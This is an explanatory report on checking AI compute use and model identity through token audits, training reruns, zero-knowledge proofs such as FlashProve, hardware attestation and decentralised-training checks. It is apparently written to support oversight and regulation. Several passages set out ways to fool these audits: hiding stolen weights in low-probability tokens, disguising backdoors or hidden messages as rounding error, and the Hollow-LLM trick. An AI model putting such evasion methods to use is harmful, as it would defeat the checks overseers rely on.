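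With the 30-billion-parameter model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, so an auditor can't treat every such token as an attack. But if it lets them all pass, an attacker can put any token it likes in those places. Each one could carry 17 bits, which would add an average of 0.017 bits per token across the whole output and nearly double the leak. Rinberg and colleagues therefore add a second test based on the model's top choices, which include nearly all honest tokens. The auditor can tolerate a badly scored token if it ranks in the top eight and treat it as dangerous otherwise. A tolerated token then carries at most three bits.

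With both tests and a false alarm rate below 1%, an attacker could send less than 0.5% of what it could send unchecked, so stealing a model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The researchers also suggest that the company could hold back and regenerate suspicious answers, or limit the traffic of users and chips that produce many suspicious tokens, without first proving that anyone cheated.

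Even so, a very large data centre could leak a lot of data. In the earlier example, which assumed 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 GPUs would leak a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. At 0.02 bits per token, they would take about 12 days.

The limit also depends on strong assumptions. The auditor needs a computer it can trust for the checks and a log that nobody can alter. The attacker must be unable to predict which answers the auditor will pick, and no data can leave by another route. An attacker might also find prompts that give the model more plausible choices than usual, a possibility the paper leaves to future work.

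### Why training is different

This evidence does not apply directly to training, where differences grow from one step to the next. In the token checks, the weights stay fixed and the auditor calculates each token from the operator's own text, so one mismatched token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Yao and colleagues found that error did not build up steadily from one operation to the next within a single pass through a model.

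Restarting each segment from the operator's checkpoint limits this drift, but it doesn't remove changes the operator made on purpose, because each new segment starts from the altered weights.

Under the rule in *SciCheck*, changes small enough to pass each check could still add up. The auditor, another scientist, first repeats segments of their own training run to see how much honest results vary. The tolerance is the largest difference they find, multiplied by a safety margin. If that comes to 1% of the distance the weights move in a segment, an operator could push the weights by almost that much in every segment and pass every check. Over 10,000 segments of similar length, pushes in the same direction could add up to nearly 100 segments' worth of movement, if later training didn't undo them. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and add up to only about one segment's worth.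 An auditor could look for mismatches that keep pointing the same way, but *SciCheck*'s rule uses only the size of the largest mismatch.

Yao and colleagues suggest extending their method to training by finding the first disputed step and then the disputed operation within it, but they haven't tested this. Part of reinforcement learning is easier to check, because the model's attempts at each task are ordinary inference. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on many people's computers, with TOPLOC checking the attempts. Checking an attempt was up to 100 times faster than generating it, but the checks did not cover the calculations that updated the model's weights.

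### Can a tolerance stop a deliberate cheat?

Badash and colleagues object that tolerances like TOPLOC's have no formal guarantee. A method may separate honest work from a crude substitution and still fail against someone who designs a harmful change to look like rounding error. Earlier attacks on proof-of-learning exploited the small differences it allowed, which shows that the danger is real. Cankaya adds that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the auditor's system, then use only the methods that work.

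The usual reply is that an audit can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Suppose 1% of an operator's records are false, and the auditor notices a false record only a tenth of the time when checking it. After 300 checks, the auditor has a 26% chance of catching the operator, well above the 10% needed to deter cheating when the penalty is nine times the gain.

But this reply holds only if every check has some chance of catching the cheat. If the operator has found a change that always stays within the tolerance, 300 checks are no better than one. The reply is therefore strongest against cheats that save a lot of computing power, such as using a smaller model or skipping training steps, because these tend to change the results a great deal. It is weaker against a switch to a slightly less precise number format, and weakest against a backdoor or hidden message, which may need only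 tiny changes.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an operator that risks punishment anyway has less reason to be honest. Yao and colleagues calculate how large the penalty must be:

penalty > saving from cheating ÷ (chance of punishing a cheat − chance of punishing an honest operator)

Suppose cheating saves $60 on a job and the auditor catches 5% of dishonest jobs. With no false alarms, the penalty must exceed $1,200 to deter cheating. If the auditor also wrongly penalizes 1% of honest jobs, the penalty must exceed $1,500, which would cost honest operators an average of $15 per job. With a 4% false alarm rate, the penalty must exceed $6,000, and the average loss rises to $240. At 5%, no penalty is large enough, because honest and dishonest operators are equally likely to be punished.

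## Can cryptographic proofs replace trusted hardware?

Most of the checks described so far require the auditor to trust a device or repeat the operator's work. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The operator sends a file containing the proof, and the auditor checks it on an ordinary computer, without seeing the model or trusting the chip that ran it. Generating the proof takes the operator a large amount of extra computation.

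### What a proof contains

A proof system first turns a program into equations. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, in *Spain*, give a small example, a program that takes three numbers and calculates:

output = (x² − 4) × (y + 3z) − 2

They split it into two equations with one multiplication each, which share an intermediate value, w:

- w = x × x − 4
- output = w × (y + 3z) − 2

If x is 3, y is 2 and z is −1, then w is 5 and the output is −7. Anyone who can supply a w that fits both equations has in effect run the program. A language model can also be written as a list of equations like this, but the list is enormous.

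The operator commits to all the intermediate values and then answers random questions about them. Freivalds' algorithm, a classic test of matrix multiplication, shows why a few random questions can be enough. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4);
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8);
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the original pair also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If C were wrong, the two results would almost always differ, provided the auditor picked from a large range of numbers. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the test takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing C the usual way.

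Modern proofs apply related tests to the whole list of equations at once. The proof consists mainly of commitments, answers to the random questions, and evidence that the answers match the commitments. To make it zero-knowledge, the operator mixes random numbers into the answers so that they reveal nothing about the hidden values.

### Why proving costs more than computing

The operator has to do the original calculation, then encode and commit to its intermediate values. The encoding takes the most computation. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at twelve, so these numbers have no natural order. A processor can compare two 32-bit numbers in one instruction, but to prove the same comparison, the operator typically supplies 32 separate bits and satisfies 33 equations. DeStefano and colleagues put the overhead of existing general-purpose systems at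 100,000 to a million times the original computation.

Floating-point numbers make this worse, because every addition involves lining up two numbers and rounding the result. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares how long it takes to prove the matrix multiplications in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, for a single token. The estimate for floating-point arithmetic was 33.9 hours. With integers it took 95 seconds, about 1,300 times less.

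Rounding also breaks Freivalds' shortcut. The two sides of the test add numbers in different orders, so they can round to different results, and the test can then reject a correct answer. Most systems therefore convert the model to integers by multiplying each number by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 100, 0.7312 becomes 73. Integers give the same sum in any order, so the proof can be exact. But the proof then covers the integer model, while the accelerator normally runs the floating-point one.

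*Spain* instead requires each equation to hold only approximately. Its designers aimed to keep the operator's overhead below a factor of 1,000 and tested it on GPT-2, among other programs. It does not hide the operator's data, so it would suit an auditor who is allowed to see the model.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

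The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each reply, which anyone with the commitment, the request and the reply can check.

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, then good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Sending the proof | 18.8 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
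| Checking the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

Proving text with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing it with ordinary software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Anthropic made this comparison with prompt processing, which uses less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead would be smaller compared with writing. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

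At this speed, checking a sample would be practical. If an operator commits to a record of all its requests and the auditor picks 300 at random, as in the earlier examples, proving those requests at 1,024 tokens each would occupy one H100 for about 47 minutes. Checking the proofs would take about 85 minutes on a 24-thread processor.

The prototype can't yet do this for a real service. According to Infobae, it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only with mixture-of-experts models, hides the weights but not the architecture, and doesn't allow the random choice of words that most services use. How long a proof takes to generate might also leak information about the weights. Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish the protocol's security properties. The fast checking program has no such guarantee, although it gave the same result as the slower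 Lean version on every test proof.

### Which model did the operator prove?

The switch to integers creates a harder problem. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports a test from FlashProve's documentation that used 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. None matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The researchers scored these replies without producing full proofs.

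An auditor who demanded an exact match would have rejected all 192 replies, even though no one had cheated. The two models could still be very similar. Even if they agreed on 98% of tokens, a 300-token reply would match throughout only about 0.2% of the time.

The operator could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model, so that customers receive exactly what the proof covers. Otherwise the auditor has to accept some replies that differ from the integer model's top choices. FlashProve offers looser scoring rules for this, but Ticong notes that a reply that passes them may have come from somewhere else. The auditor therefore still has to choose a tolerance, even though the proof of each score is exact.

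In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the floating-point calculation directly. The server runs its normal software and records the inputs and outputs of each block of the model. The operator then proves that each block in a random sample falls within a rounding limit. The limit applies to each block separately, using the inputs the chip actually received, so rounding errors don't build up through the model. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks exceeded its limit.

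Song's system is at an earlier stage than FlashProve. Proving one reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. The default settings allow an operator to skip just under half the computation in every reply. Lowering that share to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove each reply. Long texts are a separate weakness. Song estimates that on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, an operator could skip up to 34–55% of the computation by ignoring words that barely affect the result, because the change would look like rounding error. Recording one more value from the attention step reduces this to 19–37%.

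A valid proof may also be weak evidence of how much compute the operator used. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which an operator commits to a seemingly large model but fills much of it with zeros or simple patterns. The replies come from the committed weights, but the operator can skip most of the arithmetic. An auditor who assumed the operator had done all the computation for a 400-billion-parameter model would overstate the confirmed compute.

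These proofs are therefore better suited to identifying a model than to measuring compute. An evaluator could publish the commitment for a model it had tested, and users could check that they were getting the same one. Participants in the AViD workshop thought it was commercially useful, and feasible with current methods, to prove which version of a model is running. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that such proofs could also help verify compliance with international requirements to pace AI development.

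### A proposal for proving training

Training adds the backward pass and weight updates, then repeats everything up to a million times. Earlier proofs of training covered small models or a single step of fine-tuning. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify the training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has built it, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029.

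Their design works as follows:

1. **Commit to the plan.** The operator writes a private specification of one training step, including the model's architecture, number formats and random seeds. It publishes a hash that covers the specification, the training data and the initial weights. It can also publish limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. **Prove the first step.** The auditor picks random items from the committed data. The operator trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
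3. **Hash the work.** At every later step, the operator's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The operator publishes these hashes in a chain, so it can't change an old one unnoticed.
4. **Record the network.** Taps between the servers separately hash the data that the chips exchange.
5. **Pick the challenges.** Once the auditor has signed off a stretch of the chain, it picks random steps and random values within them.
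6. **Prove the sample.** The operator reloads the weights it saved for each chosen step and repeats the work on its own GPUs. It then proves that the results match the earlier hashes and that the sampled arithmetic is correct. Each proof also carries a running total of FLOP and shows that the total is below the published limit.

The auditor never sees the model or the data, but the operator has to store recent weights so it can answer challenges. In the earlier example, this takes 81 terabytes per 100 steps, or about 400 terabytes if the operator must also prove the optimizer's updates.

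The design is particularly good at catching an operator that reports too little compute for a declared run:

- A model with wider layers has larger weight matrices, so a randomly chosen weight won't fit the declared shape.
- A model with extra layers produces different corrections and more network traffic.
- Extra training data won't be in the committed dataset. If the operator used twice the declared data, seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding some of it. If it used 10% more, the auditor would need 49.
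- Extra training steps add rounds of traffic between servers, which the taps can count.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that testing for these four would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. But finding a second, undeclared run on chips without taps would still require compute accounting.

### What the 2–10% covers

The paper estimates that its design would add 2–10% to the cost of training. That figure covers only the extra work during the run, and most of it comes from making the chips give repeatable results. Proving is a separate cost, which the paper estimates for a $100 million run:

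| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% of training |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% of training |
| Proving one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about $14,000 |
| Proving a mix of 10,610 challenges, ten of them complete steps | about $326,000, or 0.33% of training |

These numbers are much lower than an earlier estimate from Baker and colleagues, which the paper cites as putting the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made three main changes. First, the operator's GPUs repeat the work outside the proof system, which only has to check the results. Second, the proof system uses equations designed for floating-point arithmetic, about 90 per multiplication and addition, instead of imitating a general processor, which would take about 1,000 cycles. Third, the auditor checks only a small share of the steps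 and, within each matrix, only 4,605 entries. A sample of that size would almost certainly catch an error in 1% of the entries, but it would miss an error in 0.01% of them about 63% of the time.

The third change accounts for the low total, because proofs still take far more computing than the work they cover. The seven-hour estimate is for a batch of 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, one H100 could do the training arithmetic for that batch in about 13 seconds, while the proof would take about 26 million GPU-seconds, or two million times as long. Proving a real training step in full would take considerably more computing, because each step in the earlier example of a million-step run covers about 15.6 million tokens, and every correction to a weight is a sum over all of them.

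Sampling can easily miss a single altered step, just as it can when an auditor repeats the work. The paper spreads its 10,610 challenges over 100,000 steps, so the auditor would miss that step at least 89% of the time.

The cost estimates could also change once someone builds the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that each operation could need 50 to 150 equations and that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic. Their figure of 90 equations assumes that a chip adds products one at a time and rounds each result to the nearest value. Badash and colleagues found that an H100 adds sixteen products at once, so the equations would have to reproduce that behaviour or they would reject honest work.

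### The hardware that remains

The proposal removes the need to trust the accelerator's own reports, but it still relies on other hardware, most importantly the network tap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without an independent record, an operator could invent a consistent set of hashes for work that never happened. They prefer a tap that the auditor owns. As a temporary substitute, they suggest network cards that sign their own records, which would mean trusting a manufacturer again.

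The taps also miss the traffic between chips in the same server. Covering it might require a trusted execution environment in each GPU, and current environments can't hash that traffic continuously. Even for traffic between servers, nobody has a standard way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model, because Nvidia's communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings.

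The operator must also use deterministic kernels, and the proof system needs separate equations for each type of chip. Specialists currently have to work these out by hand for Nvidia, AMD and Intel accelerators. An operator with an unusual chip would have to wait for someone to work out that chip's equations.

Even then, an honest operator's hardware sometimes makes errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 68-day run in the earlier example would have about 270 to 2,700 of them. Any of these could cause a false alarm, and a dishonest operator might disguise its changes as such errors.

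So far, the design covers only the initial training of dense models in one data centre. This is a serious limitation because it excludes reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly rely on, and mixture-of-experts models, which include many of today's largest models. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, so no model could currently use both.

Extending the design would take more research, but the biggest risk is in the part of training it is already meant to cover. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose starting with a model of at least a million parameters, about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They say the protocol will need a new design if that fails for a fundamental reason.

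## Who is left out when strong hardware security is required?

Every method of checking compute works with only some chips. An honest owner with unsupported chips may have no way to prove its honesty, so the choice of what evidence to require also determines who can take part.

### Hardware that doesn't qualify

Attestation has the shortest list of suitable hardware. For programs running in protected containers, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists four GPUs: the H100, the H200, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 server card. The server also needs a recent Intel or AMD processor. Its owner has to put every GPU into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine, so the owner of an eight-GPU server can't attest two GPUs and use the other six normally.

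The list leaves out the A100 and all of Nvidia's consumer cards. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, describes attestation on the A100's generation as more of a proof of concept. The DGX Spark, a desktop computer, has no confidential computing even though its chip is from the newer Blackwell generation, according to another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

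University researchers may often lack suitable chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a Stanford paper, reports experiments on three older GPUs, none of which is on Nvidia's list. One team's equipment is weak evidence about universities in general, but the price of replacing it is an obstacle. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts an H100 at $40,000, so eight would cost $320,000, not including the rest of the server.

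Other chipmakers offer attestation too. AMD says its MI350P accelerator can prove its identity and works with AMD server processors that protect a whole virtual machine. But an auditor has to support each company's system separately, and may leave out the smaller companies. insideHPC's *AMD Announces New GPUs, Development Platform, Rack Scale Architecture* (2025) put Nvidia's market share at over 90%.

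China is developing its own chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* reports growing requirements to use them domestically. Huawei offers attestation for virtual machines on its Kunpeng server processors. The research prototype *GuardAIn* added attestation to Huawei's Ascend 910A AI chip by modifying its firmware. But a foreign auditor may not trust keys that Huawei controls, which is a harder problem than adding attestation. A rule that allows only attested chips therefore allows only chips attested by a company the auditor trusts.

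Auditors can also lack the right hardware. An exact rerun with ordinary software requires the same type of chip the operator used. Ansari recounts that the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese auditor might therefore be unable to buy the chips it needs to check an American training run.

### One network under three rules

Prime Intellect is a company that trains models on computers scattered around the world. In July 2025, 1,253 GPUs joined one of its projects, according to its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). They included 736 data-centre GPUs, in 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each. Many of the other 517 were consumer cards.

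Suppose a network has the same 92 servers and 517 consumer cards, with each card in a different person's home. The network answers questions with a model small enough to fit on one consumer card. If a consumer card is an eighth as fast as an H100, and an H200 is as fast as an H100, the network has the computing power of about 801 H100s.

If the network accepts only attested chips, the 92 servers qualify if they have the right processors, and all 517 homes drop out. The network loses 85% of its machines but only 8% of its computing power. An auditor can conclude that genuine chips of a known type started the approved software, and that software could sign a count of the tokens it processed. The evidence is weaker than a large cloud company's would be, because all owners in this network have physical access to their own machines, and trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't reliably withstand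 physical attacks. The Stanford team warns that extracting the attestation key from a single GPU is enough to destroy a client's security guarantees.

If the network approves only the H100 and checks work by rerunning it exactly, 43 servers qualify, with 43% of the computing power. It could probably also approve the H200 without loosening the check, since the two chips gave identical results in Cankaya's tests. Owners don't need a TEE or a particular processor, but they must use the approved software and record settings such as the batch size. An auditor with an H100 can then confirm that sampled answers came from exactly the declared model in the declared number format. The auditor can't tell whose chip did the work, because an owner could have paid someone else with an H100 to do it.

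If the auditor accepts any chip and allows a tolerance when comparing answers, all 609 machines qualify. The auditor can then conclude that the sampled answers are close to what the declared model would produce, which rules out a very different model but perhaps not a slightly compressed one. The auditor learns little about which chips produced the answers.

Admitting the consumer cards also weakens the check on everyone else if the auditor uses one tolerance wide enough for every honest chip. The auditor could instead set a separate tolerance for each type of chip, but would then need to know which type each owner has. Otherwise, an owner with an H100 could claim to have an older card and receive a looser tolerance.

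These conclusions apply when the network answers questions with a finished model. If it were training a shared model, the third rule would support much less, because nobody has shown that a tolerance-based check works reliably on updates to a large model's weights.

### Prime Intellect opens the door partway

Prime Intellect's first large model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run that used up to 112 GPUs at a time, contributed by 30 providers. The GPUs were spread across five countries, but they were all the same type of chip, the H100.

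Each server trained on its own for about 38 minutes, then averaged its changes with the others'. If a server failed to send a signal for six seconds, the system dropped it. This catches a machine that has crashed, but a dishonest one can keep sending signals. Prime Intellect published the data, the code and checkpoints saved during the run. To repeat part of the training exactly, an auditor would also need to know which servers took part in each round of averaging and which data each had read.

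The company's next model, *INTELLECT-2*, let strangers contribute. It was trained with reinforcement learning. Their machines generated the attempts at each task, and a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted updated the weights. According to the launch announcement, a computer with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part. A single RTX 3090 was not enough, because it has 24 gigabytes of memory and the model's weights take up 62 gigabytes, so some owners would have been left out even without any security requirement. The paper thanks 18 contributors by name or username, at least one of whom is a company researcher.

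Prime Intellect checked the attempts with TOPLOC, which compares a model's internal values within a tolerance, and added three checks on ways a contributor might save work or inflate its results:

- **Using a smaller model.** TOPLOC alone can miss an answer that a smaller model wrote, so the validators also looked at how likely the declared model considered each token. Text from a smaller model contains too many tokens that the declared model considers very unlikely.
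- **Stopping early.** An answer had to reach the maximum length or end where the declared model gave ending a probability above 10%.
- **Choosing easy questions.** The contributor's address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions determined which questions it received.

A contributor that failed a check received a penalty and lost its place in the network.

Generating attempts took roughly four times as much computation as updating the weights, so the contributors did about four fifths of the computation. An outside auditor still has to trust Prime Intellect for the other fifth and, because the company ran the validators, for the checks.

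The July 2025 project, which generated training data rather than training a model, gives the best evidence on false alarms. Prime Intellect reports 37 among four million answers, a rate of 0.000925%. TOPLOC's original hardware tests were too small to rule out a rate of 0.25%. The true rate may be higher than 0.000925% if the validators checked only a sample. If they checked a tenth of the answers, it would be about 0.009%. The reported rate also doesn't measure how many cheats went undetected.

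In November 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model. According to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company trained it on 512 H200s, so the largest of the three models again used a single type of data-centre chip.

### Gensyn tries it both ways

Gensyn, the company behind the auditable model Open-1B, accepted a much wider range of machines in an earlier project, RL Swarm. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of community members took part, some with laptops such as MacBooks. Spheron's setup guide, *Gensyn RL Swarm*, lists consumer cards from the RTX 3090 to the 5090, data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100, and computers without a GPU if they had 32 gigabytes of memory.

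Many kinds of machine could join because each trained its own small model and shared its answers with the others as plain text. Differences in rounding didn't matter, since no machine had to reproduce another's weights.

After each round, a computer could request a test question from Gensyn's "judge", which scored its answer. After about 175 rounds, models with half a billion parameters scored higher when trained in the swarm than when trained alone, while a slightly larger, stronger model did about equally well either way. These scores measure skill at puzzles and don't show how many FLOP went into training. A participant could also have gotten the answer from a better model. Gensyn logged contributions on a blockchain, which can show who submitted something but not how they produced it.

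Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* now says that no official swarms are running. According to Gensyn's *Overview*, the company has moved its focus to a prediction market, where it settles bets using its work on reproducible computation.

Almost nobody could help train Open-1B, but anyone with an ordinary computer can check a step of its training. An outsider can therefore conclude much more about Open-1B's training than about RL Swarm's. Gensyn opened RL Swarm to people who supply computing power and Open-1B to people who check it, but a project can be open to both.

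### What strict and open rules cost

The case for a strict rule is that strangers on the internet can easily invent evidence. Without attestation, a participant can report a chip it doesn't own, and an auditor may have no independent record to check the claim against. Attestation makes this much harder because the participant has to break into a real chip first.

But a strict rule gives the chipmaker a lot of power, because it decides which products can attest, can revoke their keys, and can charge more for the ones that qualify. When one company has over 90% of the market, its product decisions come close to being a licensing system. The rule also weakens one of the main attractions of decentralised training. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, argues that improvements in distributed training make it less likely that a few owners of very large data centres will define frontier AI. In the hypothetical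 network, the attested-only rule barely reduces the total computing power but removes 517 of the 609 machines.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, reply that better hardware would let governments have both wide access and security. They compare it to the odometer, which helped honest used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. If secure processors and enclosures were built into AI chips, buyers could prove how they used the chips, so countries could export them more widely. They propose a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to develop open designs that any chipmaker could adopt.

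This argument is good, but it concerns chips that nobody has built yet. Open designs could let more companies compete, although auditors would still have to decide whose keys to trust. The programme would not help someone who already owns an A100, and the new chips would take years to replace those already in use.

Open rules also create work for the people doing the checking. In Prime Intellect's July 2025 project, checking an answer typically took a twenty-fifth as much computation as generating it, so checking every answer would add about 4% to the total. Repeating all the work exactly would add about 100%. Someone also has to settle disputes over results near the edge of the tolerance.

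Cheating is also harder to punish in an open network. A company that cheats a regulator may face prosecution, but an anonymous participant can lose only its deposit and unpaid earnings, and may be able to return under a new name. To deter participants with so little to lose, the network has to check most of what newcomers submit, so that cheating is likely to be caught, or require a larger deposit, which shuts out people with less money.

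### Exempting small clusters

A government could avoid excluding small owners by requiring no evidence from them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). A lab could keep two eight-H100 servers, but a third in the same building would put it over the limit. A lab using RTX 3090s would exceed the memory limit at 54 cards, even though they would have the computing power of only about seven H100s under the assumption used above.

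Each machine in the hypothetical network would be exempt on its own, but the whole network would not be, because the treaty also counts chips that work together over a network. The exemption therefore helps a university lab working alone more than a decentralised project.

Exempting small clusters also helps cheats hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes an evader that secretly spreads thousands of GPUs across small sites and denies wrongdoing if an inspector finds one. Matching the 16,384-chip cluster in the earlier examples would take 1,024 sites with 16 H100s each. The treaty's network speed limit of 25 gigabits per second is meant to stop exempt clusters from training a dangerous model together, but INTELLECT-1 was trained on servers with connections of only 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025)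 adds that an operator could disguise the pattern of exchanges between sites by making them less frequent.

For now, the small scale of decentralised training limits the risk of exempting it. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade. According to Ansari, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If both trends continued, the thousandfold gap would close in a little over four years, so a government that adopts an exemption today would probably need to revisit it by about 2030.

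Lowering the limit would make evasion harder, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that it would also make tracking more difficult and intrusive. A limit of eight H100s would double the number of sites an evader needed, but would also bring a lab with two servers under inspection. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends combining limits on memory and computing power with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. The last three don't depend on security features in the chip, so they don't shut out owners of older hardware.

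Consumer devices may not need checking. Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Plan A covers AI chips but not phones or laptops. It estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

### Retrofitting and mixing evidence

Some older chips might qualify after a firmware upgrade. *GuardAIn* shows that new firmware can add attestation to at least one existing AI chip. But Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a university can't upgrade its A100s without the company's help. Some chips already have performance counters, but Ansari considers these the weakest basis for measuring compute against a determined cheat, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation of cooperative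 companies and developing separate, enclosed processors for harder cases.

An auditor could also accept different evidence from different owners. The main methods need different hardware and depend on different people:

| Check | What the operator needs | What the auditor needs | Whom the auditor trusts | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | a supported GPU and server processor | an ordinary computer | the chip's designer, factory and key holder, and whoever guards the machine | mostly data centres with recent chips |
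| Exact rerun | repeatable software | the same type of chip, or software that gives the same results on other chips | its own computer and software | owners of an approved chip, or of any chip the reproducible software supports |
| Tolerant rerun | any chip that can run the model | any chip that can run the model | its own computer and whoever measured the tolerance | almost anyone for finished models; unproven for large training runs |
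| Network taps | a site where taps can cover every outgoing cable | taps, secure storage and computers for reruns | the tap's makers, unless both sides can check the design | data centres with any brand of chip, but not scattered home computers |
| Cryptographic proofs | a supported model, a lot of extra computation and, for training, taps | an ordinary computer | the proof software and, for training, the taps | operators of a few models today; nobody yet for large training runs |

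In the hypothetical network, the auditor could require attestation from the 92 servers and use a tolerance for the 517 consumer cards. Even if every home user cheated, the servers would provide 92% of the computing power. That is close to the 95% that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests an auditor should be able to account for. But the auditor shouldn't let the servers' owners choose between the two checks, because a cheat would choose the weaker one.

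The network could also assign work according to the evidence each machine can provide. Prime Intellect did this when it let strangers generate attempts but kept the weight updates on a trusted cluster. This lets more people help without controlling the part that is hardest to check, but someone has to own the trusted cluster.

### Letting more people check

Making arithmetic reproducible across chips would remove the need for a tolerance and allow more operators to take part, but it would greatly reduce the network's computing power. At the fivefold slowdown measured for Open-1B, the hypothetical network would fall from the equivalent of 801 H100s to about 160. Excluding every consumer card would remove the equivalent of only 65 H100s, so exclusion is the better choice if the goal is to train a model quickly.

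The stronger reason to accept the slowdown is that it lets more people act as auditors. A client could hire a university with old GPUs or a competitor with a different type, instead of depending on the few companies that can afford the operator's hardware. It also helps auditors who can't buy the operator's chips because of export controls. Gensyn's software doesn't yet cover Huawei's AI chips, but a Chinese auditor could still check a step on an ordinary processor, which would take longer.

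## What can regulators and auditors use now?

Current laws require much less than these methods could provide, and regulators generally rely on the developer's own figure unless they have reason to doubt it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, even if it releases the model as open source.

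In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lets developers choose how to estimate the total and describes two methods. One is the 6ND formula. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

With either method, the developer must believe its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission also expects the developer to write down its method and assumptions.

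Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests covered security, outside evaluations, copyright and training data.

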